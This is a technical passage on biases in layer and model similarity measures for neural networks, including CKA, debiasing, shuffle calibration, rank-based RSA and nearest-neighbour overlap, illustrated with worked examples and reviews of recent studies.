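Wang and colleagues found a case in which ordinary CKA gets the direction of a difference wrong. They prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions and averaged the final-layer hidden states of the 128 tokens it generated for each caption. They then compared these averages with the vectors that DINOv2, an image model, computed from the images. Debiased CKA was 0.41 for the averages and at most 0.29 for any single token position.

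Averaging might have helped just by cancelling noise, so Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged states and recomputed the scores 100 times. The noise lowered debiased CKA when captions and images matched and made no consistent difference when they were shuffled. It raised ordinary CKA, which would have made a noisier representation appear closer to the images.

The chance formula explains this, because noise that is equally strong in all directions raises the effective dimension, which raises the score of unrelated data. Wang and colleagues also write that shuffling the pairs increased ordinary CKA. Shuffling alone can't raise the chance level, because it leaves both effective dimensions unchanged. They may mean that noise raised the score of shuffled pairs too.

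Debiasing made no difference to the conclusion of another study, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 23 language models in 276 pairs, including each model with itself. The pairs played cooperative games and wrote stories, poems and other texts together. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better but wrote less original texts. In a word-guessing game, for example, the number of correct guesses was about 66% higher at the top of the observed range of similarity than at the bottom. The paper reports consistent trends with four versions of CKA, two of them debiased.

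This agreement was more likely because they asked whether more similar pairs behave differently, which depends on differences between scores and not on their absolute level. They also used between 817 and 1,319 prompts per dataset, with one token from each, and the scores ranged widely, from 0.106 to 0.92 on Wikipedia text. A modest chance level shared by all pairs would hardly affect a comparison between pairs.

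The lowest score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3, even though models from the same family usually scored higher. A small sample can't explain such a low score, because it pushes ordinary CKA upwards. The cause may be a few extreme inputs or large directions that the two models don't share.

Both studies compare different models (or a language model with an image model), so they provide little evidence about adjacent layers of one model. Scores between adjacent layers are so high that debiasing can change them only slightly.

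### Calibrating scores by shuffling

Debiased CKA needs a formula worked out for CKA in particular. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired samples.
2. Shuffle the samples of one model, recompute the score, and repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool the original score with the shuffled ones and sort them. The threshold τ is the value that only about 5% of the pooled scores exceed. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201 scores in ascending order.
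4. If the original score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report 0.

This is the relation between ordinary and debiased CKA given earlier, except that it uses a high percentile instead of the average. In simulations, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Shuffling takes little compute, because the Gram matrices are computed only once and each shuffle just reorders one of them. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card.

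The method also gives a p-value, the share of pooled scores at least as high as the original. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.

Calibration can also correct for choosing the best layers after seeing the scores. Researchers who don't know which layers of two models correspond often compute CKA for every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above their average. Deeper models have more pairs, so reporting the highest score makes them look more similar to other models even if they aren't.

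To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the samples of one model in the same way at all of its layers, recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the maximum. They repeat this to get a distribution of maxima that arise by chance, and use it to set the threshold. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, and that similarity leaves fewer independent chances of a high score. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because in simulations with pure noise that maximum still grew with the number of layers.

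Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. They compared 204 pairs of models, each with one language model and one image model, on 1,024 image-text pairs. They took each model pair's highest score over all layers and correlated these scores with the capability of the language model.

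| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neighbour overlap is the fraction of each sample's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 samples, its chance level is about 0.01 at any model width, so calibration hardly changes the score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which samples are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

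The table also partly separates the two sources of bias. Without calibration, replacing ordinary CKA with debiased CKA lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.65. The remaining correlation disappears once calibration accounts for the choice of the best layers.

Calibrated and debiased scores matched closely in the simulations, so it is less clear why ordinary CKA keeps a correlation of 0.45 after calibration while debiased CKA drops to −0.01. The figures also depend on which models are included. The RV coefficient, an older measure identical to linear CKA on centered data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on a subset of 48 pairs. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, so they provide far fewer than 204 independent data points.

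All 204 model pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. A significant result therefore shows only that two models have something in common, not how similar they are or whether similarity grows with capability.

### Similarity that has nothing to do with sample size

**Neither correction removes the effect of dominant directions.** In the variant of the four-token example where a coordinate of ±50 dominates both layers, debiased CKA is 0.998, the same as ordinary CKA. The block structure in image networks also appeared with the unbiased estimator.

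A massive activation at a single token is a partial exception. If one token has the value 2,622 on a coordinate where all other tokens have 0, that value enters the Gram matrix only through the token's product with itself, which debiasing deletes. But a second such token brings the problem back, because the dot product of the two is off the diagonal, so debiasing keeps it. That product is about 6.9 million, compared with at most 400 for ordinary tokens of length 20. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, this one pair outweighs all the others combined. A single text can contain two such tokens, as in LLaMA2-7B.

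**Layers of the same model almost always score above a shuffled baseline.** The residual connection makes a token's hidden state far more similar to its own state in an earlier layer than to another token's, even without training. A tiny p-value for two adjacent layers is therefore only evidence of the residual connection.

A more demanding baseline would keep the earlier layer fixed and shuffle only the updates, so that each token receives another token's update. If the updates vary along the same directions as the stream and are a fifth as large, the expected CKA between the stream before and after the shuffled update is 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. A measured score of 0.96 would then be no higher than the score expected from updates unrelated to their tokens.

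**Tokens from the same text are not independent samples.** Suppose there are ten texts of 100 tokens each, and each layer independently assigns one random hidden state to all tokens of a text. Two such layers are unrelated, but if hidden states have thousands of coordinates, the ten random vectors at each layer are nearly orthogonal. Both Gram matrices then have large entries for pairs of tokens from the same text and entries near 0 elsewhere. Debiasing deletes the 1,000 diagonal entries but leaves 99,000 others that link tokens of the same text, so debiased CKA is still close to 1. The sample effectively consists of ten texts, which is far too few.

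Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the texts and gives a baseline near 0, so the score of 1 would look highly significant. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees don't hold for grouped samples unless the shuffles preserve the groups. For tokens, this means shuffling only within each text or exchanging whole texts of equal length. Taking one token from each of many texts, as Potter and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

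**Similar inputs can make unrelated networks look alike.** If two inputs resemble each other, most networks will give them similar representations in the early layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested two random versions of a trained image network, made by adding strong noise to all its weights. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The first layers of the trained network and a fine-tuned copy should be more alike, but their CKA was lower, at 0.95.

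To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs. For each network, they find the multiple of K₀ that best fits the layer's own Gram matrix and subtract it. The result can have negative eigenvalues, which a valid Gram matrix cannot, so they remove these and rescale the matrix before computing CKA. The score of the random networks fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

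With only 20 images, chance similarity may account for part of these scores. If the Gram matrices have an effective dimension of 10, the chance level is 10/19, or 0.53. Cui and colleagues use the ordinary HSIC, but K₀ also has a large diagonal, so subtracting K₀ probably removes some of the chance similarity along with the input similarity.

A larger test measured how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. The correction raised the share from 24% to 50%, averaged over all blocks of layers. In the third and fourth blocks, all 50 trained pairs scored clearly higher with the correction, while none did with ordinary CKA. In the last four blocks, none did with either version.

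Subtracting the similarity of the input embeddings would probably change little for late layers of a language model. Adjacent late layers share everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream, and most of the resulting similarity is not a multiple of the input's Gram matrix. The correction also treats preserved input as an artefact. If two layers pass the input on unchanged, the subtraction leaves nothing at either layer, and CKA becomes 0/0 even though the layers are identical.

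## Rank-based and nearest-neighbour similarity

Debiasing and shuffling leave dominant directions in place, and the corrections that target those directions need a mean, variance or covariance matrix estimated from a sample of tokens. Ranking limits the influence of large values without any such estimate. The largest value in a vector gets the same rank whether it is 2,622 or 3. Researchers rank the coordinates within a vector, the dissimilarities between pairs of tokens at a layer, or each token's nearest neighbours. An outlier dimension has little effect on ranked coordinates, but it can still determine how pairs and neighbours rank.

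### Ranking the coordinates of a vector

Spearman correlation can replace cosine between any two vectors of the same width, including one token's hidden states at two layers.

1. Rank the d coordinates of each vector from 1 (smallest) to d (largest).
2. Subtract the average rank from each list of ranks.
3. Take the cosine between the two lists.

For example, let u = (50, 3, −1, 2, −4) and v = (50, −2, 4, −3, 1). Their cosine is 0.98 because of the shared 50. Their ranks are (5, 4, 2, 3, 1) and (5, 2, 4, 1, 3), which give a Spearman correlation of 0.2. Without the first coordinate, the Spearman correlation would be −0.6, so the outlier still affects it in such a short vector.

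A coordinate that holds the top rank in both vectors affects their Spearman correlation much less when the vectors are wide. It adds about 3/d, where d is the number of coordinates, or 0.0007 for a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates. If 1% of the coordinates held the top ranks in both vectors, together they would add only about 0.03. Spearman correlation is therefore a better choice than cross-layer cosine for tokens with massive activations.

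Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, showed that cosine is close to Pearson correlation. The two are equal when each vector's coordinates average 0, and in three popular sets of static word vectors, only 0.03% of these averages were more than 0.05 from 0. With cosine, as with Pearson correlation, a single outlier can therefore hide the relation between all the other values.

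Zhelezniak and colleagues tested whether ranks help by averaging the word vectors of each sentence and comparing the similarity scores with human ratings. On the 2016 edition of a standard benchmark, replacing cosine with Spearman correlation raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.62 for GloVe vectors and from 0.64 to 0.73 for fastText. The change made no difference for word2vec, whose values are roughly normally distributed, without heavy outliers.

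Most individual fastText vectors also looked normally distributed, but their sentence averages almost never did. Zhelezniak and colleagues trace this to very common words, which occur in nearly every sentence and often have outliers in their vectors. Averaging hidden states over a text may cause a similar problem if a few tokens have extreme values.

Spearman correlation doesn't change when you apply a strictly increasing function to all the coordinates of a vector, even if you use a different function for each of the two vectors. It does change under rotation, and even under the sign flips that leave an RMSNorm model's predictions unchanged. In the example, flipping the sign of the second coordinate in both vectors leaves the cosine at 0.98 but raises the Spearman correlation from 0.2 to 0.4.

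**Ranking doesn't remove an offset spread over many coordinates.** Suppose every coordinate has its own fixed mean, and these means vary as much across coordinates as each coordinate's values vary across tokens. Two unrelated tokens then have a cosine of about 0.50 and a Spearman correlation of about 0.48, because the means put the coordinates in a similar order in every vector. Subtracting the mean hidden state would bring both scores to about 0.

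**Ranking also magnifies small, noisy coordinates.** A step from 0.01 to 0.02 can change a coordinate's rank as much as a step from 5 to 50. In the earlier example, where half the coordinates don't change between two layers and the rest are faint noise, the centered cosine is 0.998, the standardized cosine is 0.5, and the Spearman correlation is about 0.86. The Spearman correlation is higher than the standardized cosine because the noisy coordinates are close to 0 and so take the middle ranks, which affect the correlation less than the extreme ones. But if nine tenths of the coordinates are noise, the Spearman correlation falls to about 0.26, while the centered cosine is still 0.98.

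### When ranks beat cosine

Parupudi compared cosine and Pearson correlation as part of a larger test of nineteen similarity measures on the same nineteen text encoders. The aim was to find out when the choice of measure affects how closely the ranking of sentence pairs by score matches their ranking by human labels.

Whether other measures beat cosine depended on how much of the variance a single coordinate held. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if its largest coordinate holds over 1% of the variance. On the nine crowded encoders, Spearman correlation beat cosine by 0.053 on average, and measures that add up absolute differences instead of squared ones also beat cosine. On the ten well-spread encoders, no measure improved on cosine by a useful margin. Across all nineteen encoders, the largest coordinate's share of the variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from the best alternative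 to cosine.

Parupudi then removed the ten largest principal components from each encoder and repeated the comparison.

| Average over seven datasets | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of cosine with human labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Lead of the best alternative | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Agreement of cosine after removal | 0.417 | 0.588 |
| Lead of the best alternative after removal | 0.007 | near 0 |

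Removing ten random directions instead left the best alternative with a lead of 0.049 on the crowded encoders, so the dominant components explain most of the advantage of rank-based measures. Removing the dominant components raised cosine's score by 0.093, more than the 0.055 gained by switching to the best alternative on the untreated vectors. On the well-spread encoders, removing them was slightly harmful, presumably because the leading components there carry useful information.

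Most of the crowded encoders were ordinary language models. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one coordinate held 15% of the variance. Most of the language models in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* would also count as crowded. Their largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average.

These results concern the order of sentence pairs within one encoder. An offset that raises all scores equally doesn't change that order, so the test can't detect it. In E5-large, random sentences had an average cosine of 0.70, but the largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance, and ranking brought no improvement. Researchers comparing layers usually interpret the level of the score, so such an offset would still mislead them.

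### Ranking the pairs of tokens within a layer

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two layers order pairs of tokens. It works as follows.

1. At each layer, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of tokens, for example one minus their cosine.
2. List the values for each layer, counting every pair once. With n tokens, each list has n(n − 1)/2 values.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists.

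Like CKA, RSA doesn't match individual coordinates between layers, so the layers can differ in width. The score stays the same if a strictly increasing function is applied to all the dissimilarities at a layer, or if the hidden states change in a way that doesn't affect the dissimilarities. With cosine, rotations and the length of each hidden state don't affect the score, but a shared offset can. With Euclidean distance, the score doesn't depend on rotations, a shared offset or the overall scale.

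In the first four-token example, where every token has the value 50 on one coordinate, the closest pairs are AB and CD in the earlier layer and AC and BD in the later one. RSA and debiased CKA both give −0.5. Both leave out each token's comparison with itself and average 0 over all re-pairings.

In the variant where the big coordinate is +50 for A and D and −50 for B and C, RSA gives 0.5 and CKA gives 0.998. RSA is less affected by the dominant coordinate here only because that coordinate takes just two values, which leaves several pairs nearly tied and lets the smaller coordinates determine their order.

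Ranking the pairs does not correct for a big coordinate if its values vary enough to determine the order of the distances. Suppose the big coordinate is 70, 30, −20 and −80 for A, B, C and D at both layers, and the dissimilarity is Euclidean distance. The differences between tokens on that coordinate range from 40 to 150, and the other coordinates are too small to change their order. RSA therefore gives exactly 1, even though the layers group the tokens differently on those other coordinates.

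Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided part of this problem by using rank correlation twice. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday objects, preceded by a varying number of worked examples, and took hidden states from the second-to-last layer. Because cosine is sensitive to outliers, their main analysis used Spearman correlation between hidden states to build each table of similarities, and again to compare the tables. Similarity to the table built with 120 worked examples rose from 0.800 with one example to 0.970 with 24.

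Using Spearman correlation inside RSA also allows comparisons between models whose coordinates don't correspond, because each table needs only one model's coordinates. But rotating a model's hidden states would still change its table, so the score depends on each model's coordinate system.

### Rescalings that change nothing

A table of cosines from a strongly anisotropic layer has nearly equal entries, which makes it tempting to subtract a baseline and stretch the rest. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, first tried this correction and then showed that it can't work. The formula was

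corrected table = (table − (1 − anisotropy)) / standard deviation of the table

The correction subtracts the same baseline from every entry and divides the result by the same positive number b. This preserves the order of the entries, and therefore the table's Spearman correlation with any other table. Pearson correlation doesn't change either, because it subtracts each table's average, which cancels the baseline. Dividing one table by b divides both the covariance and that table's standard deviation by b, so b cancels. Each table can have its own baseline and scale without affecting either correlation.

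For example, subtracting 0.003 from dissimilarities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004 gives −0.002, 0 and 0.001. The gaps between them stay the same, and dividing by any positive number scales every gap by the same factor.

Linear CKA also stays the same when a constant is added to every entry of a Gram matrix or the matrix is multiplied by a positive factor, because centering removes the constant and normalization cancels the factor. Such rescaling can change the average similarity at a layer and make a heatmap easier to read, but it can't correct a comparison between two layers.

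Jeong names three kinds of correction that could change the result: a nonlinear transformation of the entries, a correction to the hidden states before computing the table, and a transformation that uses both tables together. Some nonlinear transformations, however, change only the Pearson correlation. Taking the logarithm of all the dissimilarities, for example, leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged because it preserves their order.

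The study used RSA to compare how twelve small language models represent 21 emotions. Among the instruction-tuned versions of five models, RSA scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B was the exception. It had an anisotropy of 0.997 and scored only about 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven models, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version.

Jeong blames the anisotropy and recommends treating cosine comparisons as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. But a shared offset can't be the direct cause, because the method subtracts the average of the 21 emotion vectors before taking cosines. The entries in this model's table also varied more than those in any other model's, whereas a large offset would have made them nearly equal. A few directions of large variance could explain both facts. Numerical errors could too, since the model's later layers produced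 undefined values in 16-bit arithmetic. Removing the top components or repeating the calculation at higher precision would help distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing lists of neighbours

Mutual k-nearest neighbours keeps even less information than RSA. It ignores distances and asks only which tokens are closest to each other.

1. At each layer, find the k nearest neighbours of every token, usually by cosine.
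2. For each token, count how many neighbours the two layers have in common and divide by k.
3. Average the result over all tokens.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) illustrates this with a news text about ice climbing. Each text is represented by the hidden state of its last token. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of the text's ten nearest neighbours in common, out of 2,047 other texts, giving a score of 0.7 for this text. Layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had none in common.

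The score depends only on each token's list of neighbours. When cosine similarity determines the neighbours, rotating all the hidden states together or changing the length of individual ones leaves the score unchanged, but adding the same offset to all of them can change it.

**Chance level.** If the tokens of one layer are shuffled at random, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). For 2,048 texts and k = 10, this is 10/2,047, or about 0.005. Wolfram and Schein also derive the standard deviation of chance scores, which is about 0.0005 in this case. Their derivation assumes that each text's neighbours are independent of the other texts' neighbours, so real shuffled scores can spread more widely.

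Depending on k, the same two layers can look identical or less similar than chance. In the four-token variant with values of ±50, A's nearest neighbour is D at both layers, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. For k = 2, A's neighbours are D and B at the earlier layer and D and C at the later one, so the overlap is 0.5, below the chance level of 2/3. For k = 3 the overlap is always 1, because there are only three other tokens.

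The choice of k may matter less with large samples. Wolfram and Schein repeated one comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with several values of k, including k = 1. The scores changed, but the pattern of which layers matched stayed the same.

**Global arrangement.** Suppose 1,000 tokens form 20 tight clusters of 50. If a later layer moves whole clusters to new positions, every token keeps its ten nearest neighbours and the overlap is 1, however much the overall arrangement changes. If the layer instead shuffles the tokens randomly within each cluster, the overlap for k = 10 is about 10/49, or 0.20, although CKA would be close to 1. For k = 49 the overlap would be 1 again, because each token's neighbours would be all the other tokens in its cluster. Gröger and colleagues' comparison of language and image models may be a real example of this difference between local and global geometry.

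### Why neighbours still need preprocessing

An outlier can determine which tokens enter a neighbour list, although the list contains no large numbers. Even a constant offset can do this if tokens differ in their distance from the average.

Suppose the hidden states of 1,000 tokens all have the value 50 in one coordinate at both layers. The remaining coordinates of each state form a vector in a random direction, unrelated between the layers. This vector has length 5 for the same ten tokens at both layers and length 10 for the rest. An ordinary token has a cosine of about 0.976 with each of the ten tokens and 0.962 with other ordinary tokens. The ten tokens are therefore the nearest neighbours of every ordinary token at both layers, and the overlap for k = 10 is about 0.999.

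After centering, the overlap drops to about 0.01, the chance level. Switching to Euclidean distance without centering wouldn't help. The offset doesn't affect Euclidean distance, but the ten tokens closest to the average are still the nearest neighbours of all the ordinary tokens.

Directions of large variance cause a similar problem that centering can't fix. If one such direction persists between layers, tokens with similar values along it will be neighbours in both layers. Standardizing or removing top components before finding the neighbours would reduce this effect, but the score would also have that correction's biases. Using Spearman correlation to find the neighbours would limit the influence of single outlier dimensions, but not of an offset spread over many coordinates.

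### Neighbour overlap across 24 language models

Wolfram and Schein used mutual nearest neighbours to compare every pair of layers across 24 models, most of them transformers with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They represented each of 2,048 web texts by the hidden state of its last token and found its 10 nearest neighbours by cosine distance. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did.

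To check that this wasn't just because neighbouring layers are alike, they cut each table of scores into overlapping five-by-five blocks and reassembled them at random. This preserves the similarity between adjacent layers but destroys the larger pattern. Scores at matching and non-matching depths differed significantly for every pair of models (p ≤ 0.005).

The clear match by depth did not hold for late layers. In the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, for example, the late layers of the two models were all relatively similar to one another, which Wolfram and Schein describe as typical. The usual late-layer result therefore doesn't depend on measures that use the size of distances. But Wolfram and Schein find neighbours using the cosine between hidden states, so shared offsets and dominant directions could still contribute. Massive activations at the first token can't be the cause,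 because the sample contains only last tokens.

The choice of texts also affects the result. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, the early and late layers of different models all became similar to one another, while the middle layers did not. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, such as "Uc". A high overlap between two layers can therefore come from one superficial feature of the input, even if the layers are at opposite ends of the model.

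How similar two models' late layers look can depend on the texts used to compare them. On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar neighbours at corresponding depths throughout. On prompts designed to test how well a model follows instructions, their neighbours overlapped much less in the late layers.

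## One pair of layers scored under every correction

Studies of these corrections use different models, texts and tests, so their results don't show how the corrections would compare on the same two layers. The example below compares them on two invented layers, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Two constructed layers

At each layer, the tokens vary along 111 directions. The eigenvalues of the centered Gram matrix, which are proportional to the variances, fall into three groups:

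- one direction with eigenvalue 100, which the layers share
- ten directions with eigenvalue 10, which they also share
- 100 directions with eigenvalue 1, which they don't share

The layers share a direction when both arrange the tokens along it in the same way. Each layer's unshared directions are orthogonal to every direction of the other layer. Each group holds a third of the variance, so a third of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer.

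In Kornblith and colleagues' formulation, CKA weights each overlap by the product of the two eigenvalues. The shared directions contribute 100² + 10 × 10² = 11,000 out of a possible 11,100, so CKA is 0.991. The largest direction supplies 90% of the possible total. Variance is even more concentrated in some language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports layers where one or two components explain 50% to 90% of it.

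In a second version of the example, the two layers do not share the largest direction either. The table gives the CKA of both versions and the chance level that each correction would produce with 1,001 tokens.

| Correction | Largest direction shared | Largest direction unshared | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or centering | 0.991 | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| Standardization, largest direction is one coordinate | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.037 |
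| Standardization, largest direction spread over all coordinates | 0.991 | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| Top component removed | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.036 |
| Top eleven components removed | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Whitening | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.111 |
| Debiasing only | 0.991 | 0.083 | 0 |

### How the first version responds

Removing the top component leaves a CKA of 1,000/1,100, or 0.909. Removing all eleven shared directions leaves the layers with nothing in common. The ten middle directions have equal eigenvalues, so their order is arbitrary, and removing components from each layer separately may delete different ones. After six removals, CKA can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.833, depending on which directions are deleted from each layer.

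Standardization gives almost the same score as removing the top component if the largest direction is a single coordinate and the remaining variance is spread evenly over 110 others, because the large coordinate then counts no more than any other. If the largest direction is spread evenly over all coordinates, they already have equal variances, so standardization changes nothing. Real models also differ in how much a single coordinate affects the score. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), deleting one coordinate clearly lowers the cosine between layers in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, but hardly changes it in Llama-3.1-8B.

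Whitening within the 111 occupied directions gives each direction the same weight, so CKA becomes the number of shared directions divided by the total, 11/111 = 0.099. Partial whitening can produce almost any score between this and the original. Adding a ridge of 1 to the eigenvalues gives 0.27, and a ridge of 10 gives 0.80. Whitening only the eleven largest directions and discarding the rest gives 1. Shu and colleagues also found that their results depended on how many dimensions they kept, and 768 of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 worked best for selecting training data.

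The 0.099 reflects how many directions the layers share, and the 0.991 reflects how well their large directions match. The large directions were more useful in a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten copies of an image network from different random starting points and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer of another copy. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while the average squared canonical correlation, which is equivalent to whitened CKA for layers of equal width, found it 10.6% of the time. But in transformers, the canonical correlation score did slightly better than linear CKA, so this isn't a general argument against whitening.

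### A correction can also raise similarity

When the layers don't share their largest direction, CKA falls to 1,000/11,100 = 0.090. Removing the top component from each layer raises it to 0.909. Correcting for dominant directions can therefore raise or lower the score, so it is not always a correction for inflated similarity.

Whitened CKA in this version is 10/111, which happens to equal the uncorrected score, even though the largest direction hides a close match between the next ten. An unchanged score after whitening is therefore not evidence that dominant directions are harmless.

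Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, ran a similar experiment on five sets of recordings from monkey brains. They replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original recording. The drop in CKA grew with the square of the replaced component's variance, while the drop in normalized Bures similarity (the overall cosine between two datasets after the best rotation) was proportional to the variance.

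In the constructed example, normalized Bures similarity equals the share of variance that the layers have in common, which is 200/300 = 0.667 when they share the largest direction and 100/300 = 0.333 when they don't. This score still gives more weight to directions with more variance, but one direction with a third of the variance isn't enough to determine almost the whole score.

The distance between the two Gram matrices also shows the effect of removal. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies the squared distance, which in the first version is 11,100 + 11,100 − 2 × 11,000 = 200, up to a constant factor. After the shared top direction is removed, it is still 1,100 + 1,100 − 2 × 1,000 = 200. The removal lowers CKA from 0.991 to 0.909 without changing the distance, because it only shrinks the total that CKA divides by. In the second version, the squared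 distance falls from 20,200 to 200, so the removal hides a real difference.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that the squared distance has an unbiased estimator and that CKA has none. But the distance depends on the overall scale of each layer, so hidden states that grow only in scale with depth would look increasingly far apart.

### The order of corrections

Debiasing and shuffling should come last, because every earlier correction can change the chance level. The raw layers have an effective dimension of about 8, which gives a chance level of 0.008 with 1,001 tokens. Removing the top component raises the effective dimension to 36, and whitening raises it to 111, which gives a chance level of 0.111 after whitening.

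The first two score columns of the table are calculated as if unrelated directions were exactly orthogonal, but in a real sample they overlap by chance. If the 100 unshared directions at one layer are instead independent of those at the other, raw CKA hardly changes (0.992 instead of 0.991), but whitened CKA rises from 0.099 to about 0.19. Debiasing brings it back to about 0.09. Correcting the whitened score with the raw layers' chance level would leave it at 0.18, so the shuffled control that Murphy and colleagues recommend must also use the whitened hidden states.

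Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Plato to Aristotle* how much debiased scores vary when the tokens are shuffled. For n tokens, the standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))) regardless of the eigenvalues, so it is 0.0014 for 1,001 tokens. The exactly orthogonal version would score about −0.013 after whitening and debiasing, roughly nine standard deviations below zero, because its unshared directions overlap less than random ones do.

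Any truncation has to come before whitening, because whitened directions all have the same variance and can't be ranked by it. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) shows that keeping more components before whitening raises every estimated canonical correlation. With 201 tokens, for example, centered data have only 200 dimensions. With 111 components from each of two layers, the two subspaces must share at least 22 dimensions, so at least 22 canonical correlations equal 1 even if the layers are unrelated.

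The order of standardization and top-component removal also affects the score. Suppose the largest direction is a single coordinate. Removing it and then standardizing the rest gives 0.909. Standardizing first shrinks that coordinate, so one of the ten middle directions becomes the top component. Removing that component gives 0.900 if both layers lose the same direction and 0.801 if they lose different ones. Standardizing before full whitening makes no difference, because whitening undoes any rescaling of the coordinates.

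Excluding unusual tokens should come before all of these steps, since each of them depends on the token sample.

Researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers must also choose whether to calibrate the scores before or after taking the highest one. Gröger and colleagues take the highest score over all pairs and then calibrate it by shuffling. Shi and colleagues object that the threshold then tends to be set by the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that is really similar. For example, a raw score of 0.090 is well above its own chance level of 0.008, but it would fall below the threshold if another pair had a chance level of 0.111. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the highest score turned an upward trend of CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). Debiased CKA largely avoids this problem because its chance level is 0 for every pair.

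### Why eigenvalues don't determine ranks or neighbours

The table has no rows for rank-based or nearest-neighbour scores because they depend on where individual tokens lie along each direction, which the example doesn't specify. CKA needs only the eigenvalues and the overlaps between directions.

If the tokens follow a bell curve along every direction, the squared distances between tokens in one layer have a correlation of about 0.991 with those in the other.

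Now suppose one token lies far out along the largest direction, like the few dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found, and the other 1,000 lie at almost the same point on it. CKA is still 0.991. But the largest direction no longer affects distances among the other 1,000 tokens, and the correlation between the two layers' distances for those tokens is only about 0.909. RSA with ranks depends almost entirely on pairs of those 1,000 tokens, because the extreme token belongs to just 0.2% of all pairs.

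Neighbour overlap can differ from CKA even more. Suppose the sample consists of 500 pairs of tokens, and the two tokens in each pair have nearly identical hidden states, perhaps because the same sentence occurs twice. Each token's nearest neighbour at both layers is the other token in its pair, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. The overlap is still 1 after removing the top eleven components, although CKA is then 0. If the sample had no such pairs, the overlap after this removal would be close to its chance level of 0.001.

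CKA can also fall close to 0 when every neighbour list stays the same. Shi and colleagues show that this can happen when an increasing function stretches all distances and the inputs vary along few directions relative to their number.

Computing cross-layer cosine and Spearman correlation between hidden states takes still more information, because both depend on the coordinates. If the shared directions point the same way in the residual stream at both layers, and the unshared directions are orthogonal there too, the overall centered cosine is 0.667.

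### The corrections side by side

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves | Bias it adds | Question its score answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | An offset shared by all tokens | Directions of large variance | Hides a vector that a layer adds to every token | Do tokens differ from the average in the same way? |
| Standardization | Unequal variances of coordinates | Large directions spread over many coordinates | Magnifies nearly constant coordinates; depends on the coordinate system | Do the layers match if every coordinate counts equally? |
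| Coordinate masking | The largest coordinates | Large directions spread over many coordinates | Deletes any signal in those coordinates | Do the layers match outside the largest coordinates? |
| Token exclusion | Extreme tokens | Coordinates that are large for most tokens | Depends on the rule for excluding tokens | Do the layers match on ordinary tokens? |
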